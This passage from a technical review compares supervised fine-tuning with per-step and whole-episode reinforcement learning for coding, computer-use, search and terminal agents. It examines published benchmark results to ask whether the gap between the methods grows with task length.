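With equal amounts of data, judging the steps added between 0.8 and 2.8 points. Each figure comes from one attempt at each of 500 tasks, so no single gain is convincing, but all four gains are positive, as are the four on SWE-bench Lite, another subset of the benchmark. The students also wasted less effort, and the one whose attempts the researchers analysed took about 10% fewer steps on the tasks it solved.

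The much larger gains in the last column come mainly from tasks that ordinary filtering drops. Without help, the Qwen teacher never produced a passing repair on 70% of the training tasks, so the student had no examples from them. Guiding the teacher with the official fix recovered many of these tasks. Running the unguided teacher four times as often used the same compute but still gave worse results than guidance. The apparent limit of filtered SFT on hard tasks may therefore be partly a shortage of successful recordings, which developers can reduce without outcome RL if they have the official fixes.

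This method isn't myopic. The program compares stretches of ten steps, so it can keep a step because of what follows, and the final test determines whether any of the steps are used to train the student. The progress score also comes from a judge that is shown how the task ends, whereas an overseer of new work would have to predict which facts will matter.

Han and colleagues use step-level feedback in both training stages. For SFT, their teacher suggests several actions at each step, and a checker with access to the hidden answer tries them out. It keeps the action that makes the most progress, after deductions for length and repetition. Compared with SFT on unedited successful recordings, this raised the smaller model's score from 33.6% to 37.8% and the larger one's from 56.4% to 59.2%. Choosing one action at a time is close to myopic selection. But the researchers keep only successful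 recordings and remove steps that turned out to be unnecessary, so later results still shape what the student copies.

For RL, they use what they call a process reward model. A model writes a list of criteria for each task, such as which files the agent should inspect and how many steps are reasonable. Despite the name, the reward model scores the attempt only after it has finished. If s is that score, between 0 and 1, the reward is

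- (1 − γ)s if the tests fail
- γ + (1 − γ)s if they pass

where γ here is a fixed weight between ½ and 1, not a discount factor. With γ at 0.7, a failed attempt earns at most 0.3 and a successful one at least 0.7. Every token in the attempt gets credit for the same total, as in ordinary outcome RL, so this isn't myopic either.

RL with this reward reached 38.9% and 63.5%, compared with 36.2% and 61.1% for RL on test results alone, starting from the same fine-tuned models. One likely reason is that this reward scores some failures higher than others, so the model can still learn when every attempt fails, which happens most often on long tasks.

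*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* gives a more controlled test of whether the placement of credit matters. RL on correctness alone scored 39.6% on the held-out tasks, while a fuller version that also gave extra credit to particular tokens scored 43.0%. When the researchers shuffled the same amount of extra credit among tokens, the score dropped to 40.0%, so most of the benefit seems to depend on crediting the right parts of an attempt. The fuller version still rewarded a correct final result, so like the others it does not measure the myopia penalty.

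### Scores by task length

Breakdowns of SFT and RL scores by task length or human completion time are hard to find for software repair. Golubev and colleagues report only overall scores for each training stage, and Han and colleagues do the same when comparing SFT with RL.

Han and colleagues do group tasks by the number of tokens the agent used. Their full system's lead over a baseline is small in the groups with the fewest tokens and larger in the groups with the most. But the full system combines better SFT data, RL and a method for choosing among actions at test time, so we can't attribute the growing lead to RL. The test-time method alone raised the larger model's score from 63.5% to 71.2%. Token use is also a poor measure of a task's length.

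*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* allows a rougher comparison because it also tests its model on SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of 731 tasks intended to require longer work. The RL scores here are for the version that gives extra credit to particular tokens.

| Measure | Verified, 270 tasks | Pro, 731 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.9% | 2.3% |
| After SFT | 35.2% | 15.7% |
| After RL | 43.0% | 20.2% |
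| Gain from RL, in points | 7.8 | 4.5 |
| RL score divided by SFT score | 1.22 | 1.29 |
| Odds of success after RL divided by odds after SFT | 1.39 | 1.36 |

The gain from RL is smaller on Pro when measured in points but larger when measured as a ratio of scores. The odds ratio in the last row is a better guide, because two agents with the same slope on the curve METR fits have the same odds ratio at every task length. Here the odds ratio hardly changes. This is consistent with the null hypothesis that RL's advantage over the fine-tuned model is the same on longer tasks, although this many tasks may be too few to detect a moderate change in either direction.

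SFT, by contrast, multiplied the odds of success by 1.16 on Verified and by nearly 8 on Pro. Demonstrations may have helped more on Pro because its problems are harder, or some Verified problems may have been in the model's earlier training data, which would have raised its score there before SFT. The two sets also differ in their projects and in how hard each step is, so the comparison can't separate the effect of task length from that of difficulty.

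## Per-step and whole-episode training of computer-use agents

A computer-use agent operates a phone or desktop through its screen. It receives an instruction and a screenshot, chooses a click, a swipe or some text to type, and then sees the next screenshot. Recordings of experts pair every screen with an action, so a developer can train the agent on single steps by rewarding each action that matches the expert's. The developer can also train it on whole episodes by letting it run to the end and checking the result, such as whether an alarm is set or a file exists. Matching recorded steps would make less sense in software repair, because there are many ways to write a good command or edit. Clicks vary less, so computer use allows an unusually close comparison between the two kinds of training.

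### One base model, several kinds of training

In *UI-S1*, Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen2.5VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that can read images, on the same set of expert recordings. They trained one copy with SFT to reproduce the expert's actions. They trained a second copy with what they call offline RL. Given the expert's history up to some step, this copy generated several actions and received more reward for those closer to the expert's. Rewards from later steps didn't count, so this is myopic optimisation with rewards based on the recording.

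A third copy learned by semi-online RL, which replays a recording as if it were a live phone. The agent acts, and its own action and reasoning go into the history. If the action matches the expert's, the recording supplies the next screenshot. If it doesn't match, the recording has no screenshot to offer, so the program substitutes the expert's action and moves on. In the main version it does this once per attempt, and a second mismatch ends the attempt. Each step earns

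r = 0.1 (valid format) + 0.4 (right type of action) + 0.5 (exact match)

where each part counts only if the agent has earned the parts before it. A click on the wrong button earns 0.5, and a swipe in place of a click earns 0.1. The agent's credit for a step also includes later rewards, discounted by γ = 0.5 per step and counted up to the next mismatch, plus a score for the episode as a whole.

The first four columns of figures below give the share of tasks completed on live phones and web pages. AndroidWorld, with 116 tasks, is the best known of these tests. The last two columns give the share of single steps the agent got right when shown the expert's history.

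| Training | AndroidWorld | AITW-Gen | AITW-Web | MiniWob++ | AndroidControl, single steps | GUI Odyssey, single steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9% | 50.5% | 28.8% | 54.0% | 52.7% | 52.4% |
| SFT | 21.7% | 58.9% | 28.5% | 46.7% | 56.1% | 43.2% |
| Per-step RL | 15.7% | 54.6% | 19.8% | 53.3% | 59.0% | 48.7% |
| Semi-online RL | 30.4% | 70.2% | 36.3% | 57.6% | 66.8% | 56.3% |
| SFT, then semi-online RL | 34.0% | 74.3% | 40.2% | 60.9% | 68.2% | 59.5% |

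Per-step RL raised the single-step score on AndroidControl by six points but added only about one completed task on AndroidWorld. SFT scored lower than per-step RL on those single steps but six points higher on AndroidWorld. The sampling error on each AndroidWorld score is about four points, so that lead isn't reliable by itself, though SFT also led on both AITW tests. Semi-online RL led per-step RL by almost 15 points on AndroidWorld, which is too much to attribute to sampling error, and by about as much on the AITW tests.

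Lu and colleagues also report the score of a model that skips SFT, which the software experiments lacked. On AndroidWorld, semi-online RL alone beat SFT alone by 8.7 points, while adding RL after SFT raised the SFT model's score by 12.3 points. Without the RL-only score, a reader might take the 12.3 points as the supervision penalty and overstate it by about 40%. Both differences are uncertain by five or six points.

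Even the 8.7-point gap isn't quite the supervision penalty, because semi-online RL, unlike outcome RL, rewards agreement with an expert and never checks during training whether a task succeeded. An RL-trained teacher could explain the gap for DeepSeek's small models, but not here, because every copy learned from the same recordings. The copies did not use equal compute, though, since RL samples several attempts at each recording.

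The low starting score of 14.9% depends partly on the prompt. The untrained model scores 22.0% on AndroidWorld with a different prompt, and this 7.1-point difference is as large as the gain from SFT. Semi-online RL without SFT also raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score from 5.0% to 13.1% and a 32-billion-parameter model's from 28.3% to 38.9%. Those runs had no per-step RL comparison, so they don't show whether larger models lose less from myopic training.

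### Credit for later steps and the agent's own history

The comparison between per-step and semi-online RL mixes two changes. Semi-online RL credits an action for what follows it, and it also trains the agent on a different kind of history. In per-step RL, the history at step t contains the expert's screens and actions:

hₜ = (s₁\*, a₁\*), …, (sₜ₋₁\*, aₜ₋₁\*)

On a live phone, the history contains the agent's own actions and the reasoning c that it wrote at each step:

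hₜ = (s₁, a₁, c₁), …, (sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, cₜ₋₁)

As with SFT on recordings, an agent trained on the expert's history never practices continuing after its own mistakes, and it never reads its own reasoning. But myopic training doesn't require the expert's history. A developer could let the agent build its own history and still reward each step separately, as Farquhar and colleagues did. The gap between per-step and semi-online RL therefore probably overstates the myopia penalty.

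An experiment with the discount factor helps separate the two changes. Lu and colleagues ran semi-online RL with γ = 0 and with γ = 0.5, and tested the resulting agents on replayed AndroidControl recordings. In this test, the agent keeps its own history, and the attempt ends at the first action that differs from the expert's.

| Training | Credit for later steps | History in training | Average share of steps before the first mismatch | Tasks completed |
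|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step RL | No | Expert's | 18.3% | 10.5% |
| Semi-online RL, γ = 0 | Only through the episode score | Agent's own | 22.2% | 11.2% |
| Semi-online RL, γ = 0.5 | Yes | Agent's own | 27.9% | 15.4% |

Taken at face value, changing the history added 0.7 points to task completion, and giving credit for later steps added 4.2. This split is rough because the score for per-step RL comes from the main experiment, while the runs with different γ made one pass through 1,000 training samples and never substituted the expert's actions. The effect of γ is better established. Lu and colleagues compared the two values under nine combinations of other settings, and agents trained with γ = 0.5 completed more tasks every time, by between 1.5 and 4.3 points.

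Even so, the gain from raising γ isn't an exact measure of the myopia penalty, because an agent trained with γ = 0 still received the score for the whole episode. If that score helped, a purely myopic agent would do worse than 11.2%. In the runs that used only the episode score, γ = 0.5 also did better by 2.5 to 3.8 points, which the paper's formula doesn't explain. Under that formula, the episode score is just the reward for the last step, which doesn't depend on γ. The discount factor apparently affected the score in some way the formula doesn't show.

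Credit for later steps matters here because the per-step reward covers only the action, and the agent also writes reasoning that it can read later. An agent that matched every one of the expert's clicks would lose nothing by learning them one at a time, since those clicks already take account of what comes next.

One AndroidWorld task asks the agent to open a photo of a receipt, then switch to a note-taking app and enter the purchases in a new file. The agent keeps only two earlier screenshots in view, so it has to write down the items and prices before the photo disappears. Writing "Monitor Stand, $33.22" doesn't improve the next click, and per-step RL gives no reward for it. The agent trained with SFT and then semi-online RL carried the details through all 12 steps. The SFT-only agent lost them and tried to create a file that already existed, and the per-step RL agent stopped after planning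 to switch apps. Lu and colleagues picked this example, so it shows how credit for later steps could help but not how often it does.

They also tested what reasoning to put in the history when the program substitutes an expert action. With no limit on substitutions, the agent scored 34.5% on AndroidWorld when the reasoning was left blank, 32.8% when the agent wrote it, and 24.0% when another model wrote it. So the source of the history can matter a good deal, even if it accounts for a small share of the gap in the rough split.

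The semi-online experiment provides little evidence about long delays because, with γ at 0.5, a reward five steps later counts for only about 3% of its value. Letting credit continue past a mismatch to the end of the recording didn't help, and lowered the AndroidWorld score by up to 1.2 points, which is within the measurement error. That is unsurprising, because once the expert's action replaces the model's, later rewards partly reflect the expert's action.

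### Does a constant deficit explain the gap?

*UI-S1* doesn't break down its results by task length, but two of its tests, both using AndroidControl recordings, allow a rough check against the null hypothesis of a constant per-step deficit. On single steps, per-step RL is right 59.0% of the time and semi-online RL 66.8%. When the agents keep their own history and must match the recording at every step, per-step RL completes 10.5% of tasks and semi-online RL 16.0%.

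If steps are independent and all tasks are equally long, a single-step accuracy of 0.59 gives 10.5% task completion at about 4.3 steps. At that length, semi-online RL's accuracy of 0.668 would give 18%, slightly more than the measured 16.0%. The difference in single-step accuracy is therefore enough to explain the whole difference in task completion.

The calculation is less accurate for partial progress. It predicts that the per-step RL agent gets through 30% of a task on average before the first mismatch and the other agent 39%, but they actually got through 18.3% and 30.6%, so per-step RL had the larger shortfall. Variation in task length and difficulty could account for some of this. The completion scores show no sign of a deficit that widens with task length, but the calculation fits too poorly to rule one out, and tasks of four or five steps are too short to test for one well.

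Results on live tasks fit the null hypothesis less well. AgentCPM-GUI-8B, another agent trained by offline RL, gets 69.2% of AndroidControl's single steps right, about the same as the best *UI-S1* agent's 68.2%, but it completes 16.4% of AndroidWorld tasks, against 34.0% for the *UI-S1* agent. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the agents differ in their starting models and data, but it shows that agents with similar single-step accuracy can differ by a factor of two in whole-task success. Across the models that Lu and colleagues compared, single-step accuracy on AndroidControl explained 47% of the variation in AndroidWorld scores, while scores on the replay test with the agent's own history explained 93%.

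### Rewarding progress

*PROGRM* (2025) compares step matching with rewards from complete live attempts. Its 427 training tasks and 150 test tasks take place in an Android app for WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. A typical task is to find a particular article and bookmark or rate it.

The main method trains a reward model to estimate Pₜ, the share of the task finished by step t, and rewards each step for the increase:

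rₜ = Pₜ − Pₜ₋₁

Scrolling up and down earns no credit because it leaves P unchanged. An agent that finds the article but gives it the wrong rating still earns credit for finding it.

The reward model needs examples labelled with progress. One version takes the labels from milestones built into the test environment. The other compares successful attempts at the same task and extracts the longest sequence of actions they share, which serves as a recipe. If an attempt has completed three of a recipe's six actions, its progress is one half.

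Progress rewards need not be myopic. If training adds them up without a discount from step t to the last step T, the intermediate values cancel:

rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T = P_T − Pₜ₋₁

Each step then gets credit for all the progress from that point to the end, so the total reward amounts to a final score with partial credit. *PROGRM* passes later rewards back to earlier turns with a discount. The paper therefore compares kinds of reward within whole-episode training, and only the step-matching method, GUI-R1, gives a step no credit for what comes later.

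| Training | All 150 tasks | Tasks across several pages |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 56.0% | 62.7% |
| Step matching | 58.0% | 62.7% |
| Outcome reward | 58.7% | 72.9% |
| Progress reward, labels from recipes | 59.3% | 69.5% |
| Progress reward, labels from milestones | 62.0% | 72.9% |

The overall scores are too close to rank the methods, since the sampling error on each is about four points. Training for 50% longer raised the best score to 67.3%, but the other methods didn't get the same extra training.

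In the last column, which covers tasks that require moving through a series of pages, all three methods that learned from complete attempts beat SFT and step matching, which tied. But the outcome reward led those two by only six tasks out of 59, and it did worse than SFT on tasks that mostly involve an operation within a page. The task groups differ in kind as well as length, so these results are at most a hint that the penalty grows with task length.

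The outcome reward was also at a disadvantage because it came from a model that predicted whether an attempt had succeeded. In tests, 22% of all attempts were failures that this model labeled as successes, compared with 1.3% for the progress model trained on milestones. Some of the advantage of progress rewards may therefore come from a more accurate judge. A programmed check of the final state would have made the comparison fairer.

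*PROGRM* also reports that success fell from 62.0% to 54.0% when each step was rewarded for the progress made over the last three steps instead of the last one. This probably isn't evidence for shorter credit, because the longer window only adds progress from earlier steps. It rewards a useless scroll for the progress of the two actions before it, which blurs the credit without giving the agent more reason to prepare for later steps.

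### Per-step training as preparation

Per-step RL can be useful as an early stage of training, even if it is a poor place to stop. *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (He, Wang et al., 2025) used it to prepare an agent for whole-episode RL in Minecraft. At each step, the agent has to choose between raw mouse and keyboard inputs and higher-level commands.

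After SFT, they trained the model with single-turn RL, which gave a reward of 1 if the action had the same effect as the recorded one and 0 otherwise. They then relabelled the training data with the commands that model tended to use, fine-tuned a fresh copy on it, and trained the copy with multi-turn RL. The multi-turn reward was for success in the whole task, minus a penalty for the amount of text the agent produced. This stage used ten times as many tokens as the single-turn stage.

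On more than 800 tasks, the full pipeline had an average success rate of 54.6%, compared with 41.6% without single-turn RL. On tasks outside the training set, the rates were 49.1% and 39.7%. The gain was largest in crafting, where the agent clicks through menus much as it would on a desktop. Success there rose from 58.0% to 78.8%, compared with a gain of only one percentage point in mining.

These figures measure how much per-step RL adds when it comes before whole-episode RL. Measuring the myopia penalty would require the score of an agent whose training stopped after single-turn RL, which He and colleagues don't give. They do report that the single-turn model had come to rely too heavily on particular kinds of command, which limited its exploration and hurt its performance on long tasks.

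### Longer tasks on the desktop

The main desktop benchmark is OSWorld, whose tasks involve office programs, browsers, image editors and system settings. OSWorld-Verified is a revised version, and OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, has much longer tasks. *CUA-Master* (Yu, Li et al., 2026) tested many models on OSWorld-Verified and OSWorld 2.0 under the same conditions, and reports average scores for each set and the number of steps the agents took.

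| Model | OSWorld-Verified score | Steps | OSWorld 2.0 score | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 86.3 | 21.1 | 64.2 | 102.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 84.2 | 19.5 | 55.9 | 90.4 |
| Qwen-CUA | 84.0 | 28.9 | 43.6 | 183.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6 | 24.6 | 59.0 | 80.5 |
| CUA-Master | 80.2 | 19.0 | 36.9 | 86.9 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 54.6 | 32.2 | 0.8 | 224.0 |

When OSWorld 2.0 was released, the best agent fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. The scores in the table are averages, so they can't be compared with that figure. Claude Opus 5's average of 64.2 doesn't mean that it completes 64% of the tasks.

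Kimi K3, Qwen-CUA and GPT-5.6 Sol score within a point of each other on the short tasks in OSWorld-Verified, but up to 15 points apart on the long tasks in OSWorld 2.0. As with the chained mathematics problems, similar scores on short tasks are weak evidence of similar scores on long ones. The models' developers used different data and training, so the gap on the long tasks can't be traced to any one method.

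Two projects show how much outcome RL can add to a desktop agent trained by imitation. In *COMPUTERRL*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 9-billion-parameter models on more than 180,000 steps from successful attempts, many of them by stronger commercial models. They then ran outcome RL with thousands of virtual desktops in parallel. Their algorithm, which they describe as step-level, isn't myopic, because the reward for each action depended on whether the whole attempt succeeded. Correctly formatted actions that contributed to the solution in a successful attempt received a reward of 1, and all actions in a failed attempt received 0.

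Lai and colleagues' best agent scored 48.9% on the original OSWorld and 48.0% on OSWorld-Verified, and they credit RL with a 66% performance gain. If that is relative to the score before RL, the agent rose from about 29% to 48.9%. The RL stage also included some supervised training. After a few hundred updates, the agent stopped improving and its choices became less varied, so they fine-tuned it on successful attempts saved from earlier in the run and then resumed RL. Some of the gain may come from this extra round of filtered imitation, although the agent only produced those attempts because of RL.

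The *CUA-Master* agent comes closest to a comparison of SFT and RL on both short and long desktop tasks. Yu and colleagues started from Qwen-3.5-27B and ran three rounds of SFT, each time with new tasks that targeted the previous model's weaknesses. By the third round they had about 115,000 tasks with successful recordings. They finished with outcome RL on about 12,000 tasks, with eight attempts at each.

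They report that the gains from SFT on simpler tasks were levelling off by the last stage, and that RL then added about 15 points on OSWorld 2.0. The agent must therefore have scored about 22 before RL, up from 0.8 for the starting model. Imitation contributed more of the improvement than RL, even on tasks that took the finished agent 87 steps on average.

To tell whether RL helped more on long tasks, we need to know how much it added on the shorter tasks in OSWorld-Verified. The rise from 22 to 36.9 roughly doubles the odds of success, if the average scores are treated as success rates. The same change in odds on OSWorld-Verified would have taken the agent from about 66 to its final 80.2, a gain of 14 points. A much smaller gain there would suggest that outcome RL's advantage over the fine-tuned model grows with task length. Yu and colleagues' account also suggests this, since they single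 out OSWorld 2.0 and another difficult benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, as where RL helped. But difficulty and the SFT starting point confound this comparison, as they did in software repair.

Successful recordings also get scarcer as desktop tasks get longer, as they do in software repair. Yu and colleagues controlled task length by building tasks from basic operations. With ordinary retries from the beginning, they obtained a successful recording for 74.0% of tasks with five operations in one application, 31.5% of tasks with 20, and 0.4% of tasks with 40 operations across five applications.

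Saving snapshots of the virtual machine avoided much of this problem. When an attempt fails, a model finds the earliest step that went wrong and describes the problem without giving the solution. The program restores the last good snapshot before that step, and the agent continues from there. With the same number of retries, this raised the success rate to 83.7% for 20 operations in one application and to 24.4% for 40 operations across five applications.

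The model that diagnoses the failures also helps build the tasks, and it is normally stronger than the agent being trained. When Yu and colleagues used the agent's own latest version instead, SFT still improved the agent from round to round, but by less.

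## Experiments that compare methods at several task lengths

Three studies compare training methods on both short and long tasks, and their results disagree. As tasks get longer, outcome RL's lead over SFT widens suddenly in a question-answering experiment but shrinks on terminal tasks. In a text-adventure game, SFT is ahead at both lengths. Much of the disagreement may come from differences in the length of the training tasks. A fourth study varies the turn budget instead of the task, which helps explain what outcome RL teaches.

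### One to sixteen questions

In *MEM1*, Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer general-knowledge questions by searching Wikipedia. They lengthened the tasks by putting more questions into each one. The agent searches for one answer at a time and lists all its answers at the end. The software deletes older text as the agent works, so the agent has to record what it has found in a running summary.

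The questions don't depend on one another, so a sixteen-question task is partly a one-question task done sixteen times, like METR's thousand one-hour problems. A longer task also requires the agent to remember earlier answers and keep track of which questions are unanswered.

The researchers trained one agent with outcome RL on two-question tasks, giving it a point for each right answer. They trained another with SFT on recordings of GPT-4o doing tasks with one, two or three questions. The totals below are the average number of right answers per task.

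| Questions | RL, total | SFT, total | RL, per question | SFT, per question | Gap per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.410 | 0.300 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.709 | 0.433 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.976 | 0.648 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 1.120 | 0.626 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 1.630 | 0.088 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 1.870 | 0.027 | 0.23 | 0.003 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 1.900 | 0.000 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |

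The gap in total score grows from 0.11 to 1.90, but longer tasks offer more points, so it would grow even if the gap per question were constant. The gap per question stays between 0.11 and 0.14 up to four questions, which fits a constant deficit. At six questions it doubles, because the SFT agent's score falls almost to zero. It narrows again at sixteen only because the SFT agent's score can hardly fall further, while the RL agent's score keeps falling.

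Several things changed between four questions and six. Zhou and colleagues raised the turn limit from 6 to 20, and the software tells the agent how many turns it has left, so both agents saw turn counts that they had probably never seen in training. The six-question tasks were also further from the task lengths in the SFT agent's recordings. A list with the wrong number of answers earns zero for the whole task, so the SFT agent would get its actual six-question score if it kept its four-question accuracy but gave the right number of answers on only 9% of tasks.

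Other results from the same experiments also suggest that the SFT agent learned a habit that fails on longer lists. Under the same set-up, the SFT agent averaged 0.027 right answers on eight-question tasks, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a related model with no training on these tasks, averaged 0.97. So a model of this size can handle eight questions without task-specific training. Errors that compound gradually would be unlikely to leave a trained agent so far behind an untrained one.

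Outcome RL doesn't always prevent such a collapse. Search-R1, which another group trained by outcome RL on single questions from the same data, got 0.23 of a point per question on two-question tasks and 0.008 on eight-question tasks. It keeps its whole history instead of a summary, so the comparison isn't controlled. But an agent trained to give only one answer may have trouble giving eight, whatever its training signal.

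The RL agent still extrapolated far better than the SFT agent, even though it trained on fewer lengths. This matters to a developer who can't obtain recordings of very long tasks. To find out whether SFT is weak on long tasks in general, the researchers would have needed to train the SFT agent on recordings with six or more questions and see whether the gap per question returned to about 0.12.

The agents also learned from different trajectories, one from its own attempts and the other from GPT-4o's. On-policy distillation could show whether this difference or the lack of an outcome reward caused the collapse. Like DAgger, it has a teacher supply target actions for the situations the student reaches, with no reward for the result. If a student trained this way still performed well at six questions, the cause would be training on GPT-4o's trajectories.

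A rule about individual turns also lowered performance. When Zhou and colleagues ended any turn with incorrect tags and deducted a point, the RL agent learned the format faster, but its final score on two-question tasks was 0.466 instead of 0.709, close to the SFT agent's 0.433. They suggest that the penalty discouraged the agent from exploring better ways to reason. The result shows that a simple and accurate judgement of each step can reduce capability, though the loss wasn't caused by myopia, because the agent still earned its reward for right answers.

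The results also depend on when in training researchers compare the methods. After about 150 updates, the RL agent was searching less and less, perhaps because fewer searches meant fewer formatting mistakes. Its searches increased again only after 200 updates. A comparison between 150 and 200 updates would have tested an agent that had learned to avoid long work.

### Training on short quests and testing on longer ones

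SFT extrapolated better than RL in experiments with TextWorld, a program that generates text-adventure games. The player types commands such as "go south" and reads a description of what happens. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on quests with four steps, two rooms and three objects. They then tested it on similar quests and on quests with eight steps, four rooms and six objects.

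Each training run had a budget of 1,000 units. A demonstration used ten units and an RL episode used one, on the assumption that human demonstrations are expensive, although the demonstrations here were the game's own solutions. Runs that combined the two methods did SFT first, then RL.

| Demonstrations | RL episodes | Four-step quests | Eight-step quests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 54% | 11% |
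| 20 | 800 | 62% | 15% |
| 40 | 600 | 72% | 44% |
| 60 | 400 | 85% | 59% |
| 80 | 200 | 95% | 35% |
| 100 | 0 | 95% | 55% |
| 0 | 5,000 (five times the budget) | 88% | 12% |

With equal budgets, SFT alone beat RL alone by 41 points on four-step quests and by 44 on eight-step quests. With five times the budget, RL nearly caught up on the short quests but still solved only 12% of the long ones. The implied per-step success rates for RL with the larger budget are 96.9% on four-step quests and 76.7% on eight-step quests, compared with 98.7% and 92.8% for SFT. RL, not SFT, therefore has the per-step deficit, and it grows from about 2 points on the short quests to 16 on the long ones.

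The quality of the demonstrations may explain why SFT did so much better here than in the question-answering experiment. The game's solutions always work, and the game always responds to a given command in the same way. These are close to the conditions under which Foster and colleagues prove that copying need not get worse with length. Demonstrations from people would probably be less consistent.

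The model could learn the longer quests through RL when it trained on them. Wang and Ammanabrolu report that the same model solved 59% of eight-step quests after RL on quests of that size, slightly more than the SFT model trained only on short ones. As with the lists of questions, an agent's score on long tasks depended heavily on the lengths it had trained on, and a comparison that ignores this can make either method look better.

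Wang and Ammanabrolu recommend the mix of 60 demonstrations and 400 episodes as the best balance. The best allocation appears to shift towards RL on the larger quests, since 80 or more demonstrations worked best on four-step quests, but the evidence for this is weak. Before any RL, models trained on 60, 80 and 100 demonstrations solved 53%, 29% and 55% of the eight-step quests. These scores differ by more than 20 points between neighbouring allocations and show no clear trend, so the mix's four-point lead over SFT alone means little.

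The longer quests also had more rooms and objects, which could have made each step harder. In a separate test, Wang and Ammanabrolu quadrupled the number of rooms and objects but kept the quests at four steps. RL's lead over the untrained model fell from 71 points to 48, although the ratio of their odds of success only fell from 36 to 34. RL's lead in points can therefore shrink on more complicated tasks even when the number of steps stays the same.

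Results also varied with the RL algorithm, especially on longer quests. PPO trains a second model, called a critic, to predict the final reward from each point in an attempt, and uses the predictions to assign credit. GRPO and RLOO have no critic and instead compare whole attempts at the same task. On eight-step quests, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 59% after PPO, 2% after GRPO and none after RLOO. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 98% of four-step quests after PPO and 97% after RLOO, but on eight-step quests PPO led by 72% to 47%. Using RLOO instead of PPO to represent outcome RL would therefore make the supervision penalty on long quests look smaller or absent.

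### Shorter and longer terminal tasks

In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model, with 122 billion parameters, to do more realistic work in a Linux terminal, such as searching hundreds of versions of a program for the one that introduced a bug, then fixing the bug. They tested the model before training, after SFT on selected recordings of successful attempts, and after a further stage of RL, which produced the final agent, T1.

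The RL reward depends on how many of the task's automatic checks the agent passes:

r = P / 20

where P is the number of passing checks. An agent that passes seven earns 0.35, whether or not it finishes the job. Yang and colleagues call this a dense process reward, but the agent receives it once, at the end. In the terms used here it is outcome RL with partial credit.

The experiments used three benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks and Terminal-Bench Hard has 100 difficult tasks, and both count only complete solutions. Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench has 46 longer tasks and gives partial credit.

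| Measure | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench | Terminal-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.8 | 18.9 | 20.0 |
| After SFT | 49.4 | 23.6 | 28.3 |
| After SFT and RL | 64.0 | 27.9 | 38.0 |
| Gain from SFT | 5.6 | 4.7 | 8.3 |
| Gain from RL | 14.6 | 4.3 | 9.7 |
| RL's share of the total gain | 72% | 48% | 54% |
| Odds after RL divided by odds after SFT | 1.82 | 1.25 | 1.55 |

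RL's advantage over the fine-tuned model appears to shrink on longer tasks. If RL had multiplied the odds of success by 1.82 on the long-horizon tasks too, the final score would have been about 36 instead of 27.9. This estimate treats the average score as a success rate, which is only approximately right. The sampling error on a score from 46 tasks is probably several points, so chance could explain much of the difference.

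Scoring may also account for some of it. An agent that passes 18 of 20 equally weighted checks gets nothing on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but would get 90% under partial scoring. If RL mainly turned near misses into complete solutions, it would raise a pass-or-fail score much more than a partial-credit score, even on the same tasks. But the RL agent had trained on partial credit, which should have helped it on a benchmark that awards partial credit. RL's share was also only 54% on Terminal-Bench Hard, which is scored pass-or-fail, so scoring is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

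The choice of which version to report also favoured Terminal-Bench 2.1. Yang and colleagues tested the agent on that benchmark every ten updates and reported the version with the highest score, which came after 110 updates. After 70 updates, the agent had scored 61.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 25.5 on the long-horizon tasks. Between updates 70 and 110, its gain over the SFT model more than doubled on the long-horizon tasks, from 1.9 points to 4.3, but rose only from 12.4 to 14.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. If those changes are real, outcome RL takes longer to improve performance on long tasks, and the gap between the methods may still have been growing when training stopped.

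Results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, split by difficulty, show a pattern similar to the one between benchmarks. All three versions of the model solved every Easy task. On Medium tasks, SFT raised the score from 56% to 58%, and RL raised it to 78%. On Hard tasks, SFT raised the score from 20% to 30%, but RL added only three more points, or one or two tasks. Outcome RL may have had too few good attempts to learn from on the hardest tasks, whereas SFT had recordings of successes. Since the same pattern appears when tasks are grouped by difficulty, the smaller gain on the long-horizon tasks may have little to do with their length.

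### Turn limits and missing long attempts

Yang and colleagues report conflicting limits on how many turns the agents could take. They state a limit of 60 turns for all three benchmarks, but they also report that T1 averaged 94.4 turns on Terminal-Bench 2.1, that some failed attempts lasted more than 400 turns, and that the limit was 500. The SFT model averaged 31.5 turns.

Either limit would complicate the comparison. A 60-turn limit would affect T1 more than the SFT model, since T1 tends to make longer attempts, and it would do the most harm on the longest tasks. With a 500-turn limit, T1 used three times as many turns as the SFT model, which may explain some of its lead on the shorter benchmark. The extra turns weren't always useful. On six tasks that T1 failed, it used 164 to 473 turns before running out of time, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, used 6 to 40.

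T1 also had little practice with attempts of this length. Its training attempts averaged about 10 turns at the start and 21 by the end. To keep slow attempts from delaying each update, the researchers launched 560 at a time, kept the first 512 to finish and cancelled the rest. They acknowledge that this favours quicker tasks and that the cancelled attempts came disproportionately from the hardest kinds of task. Discarding roughly the slowest tenth of attempts could easily make outcome RL look worse on long tasks than it is.

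### Outcome RL without a supervised start

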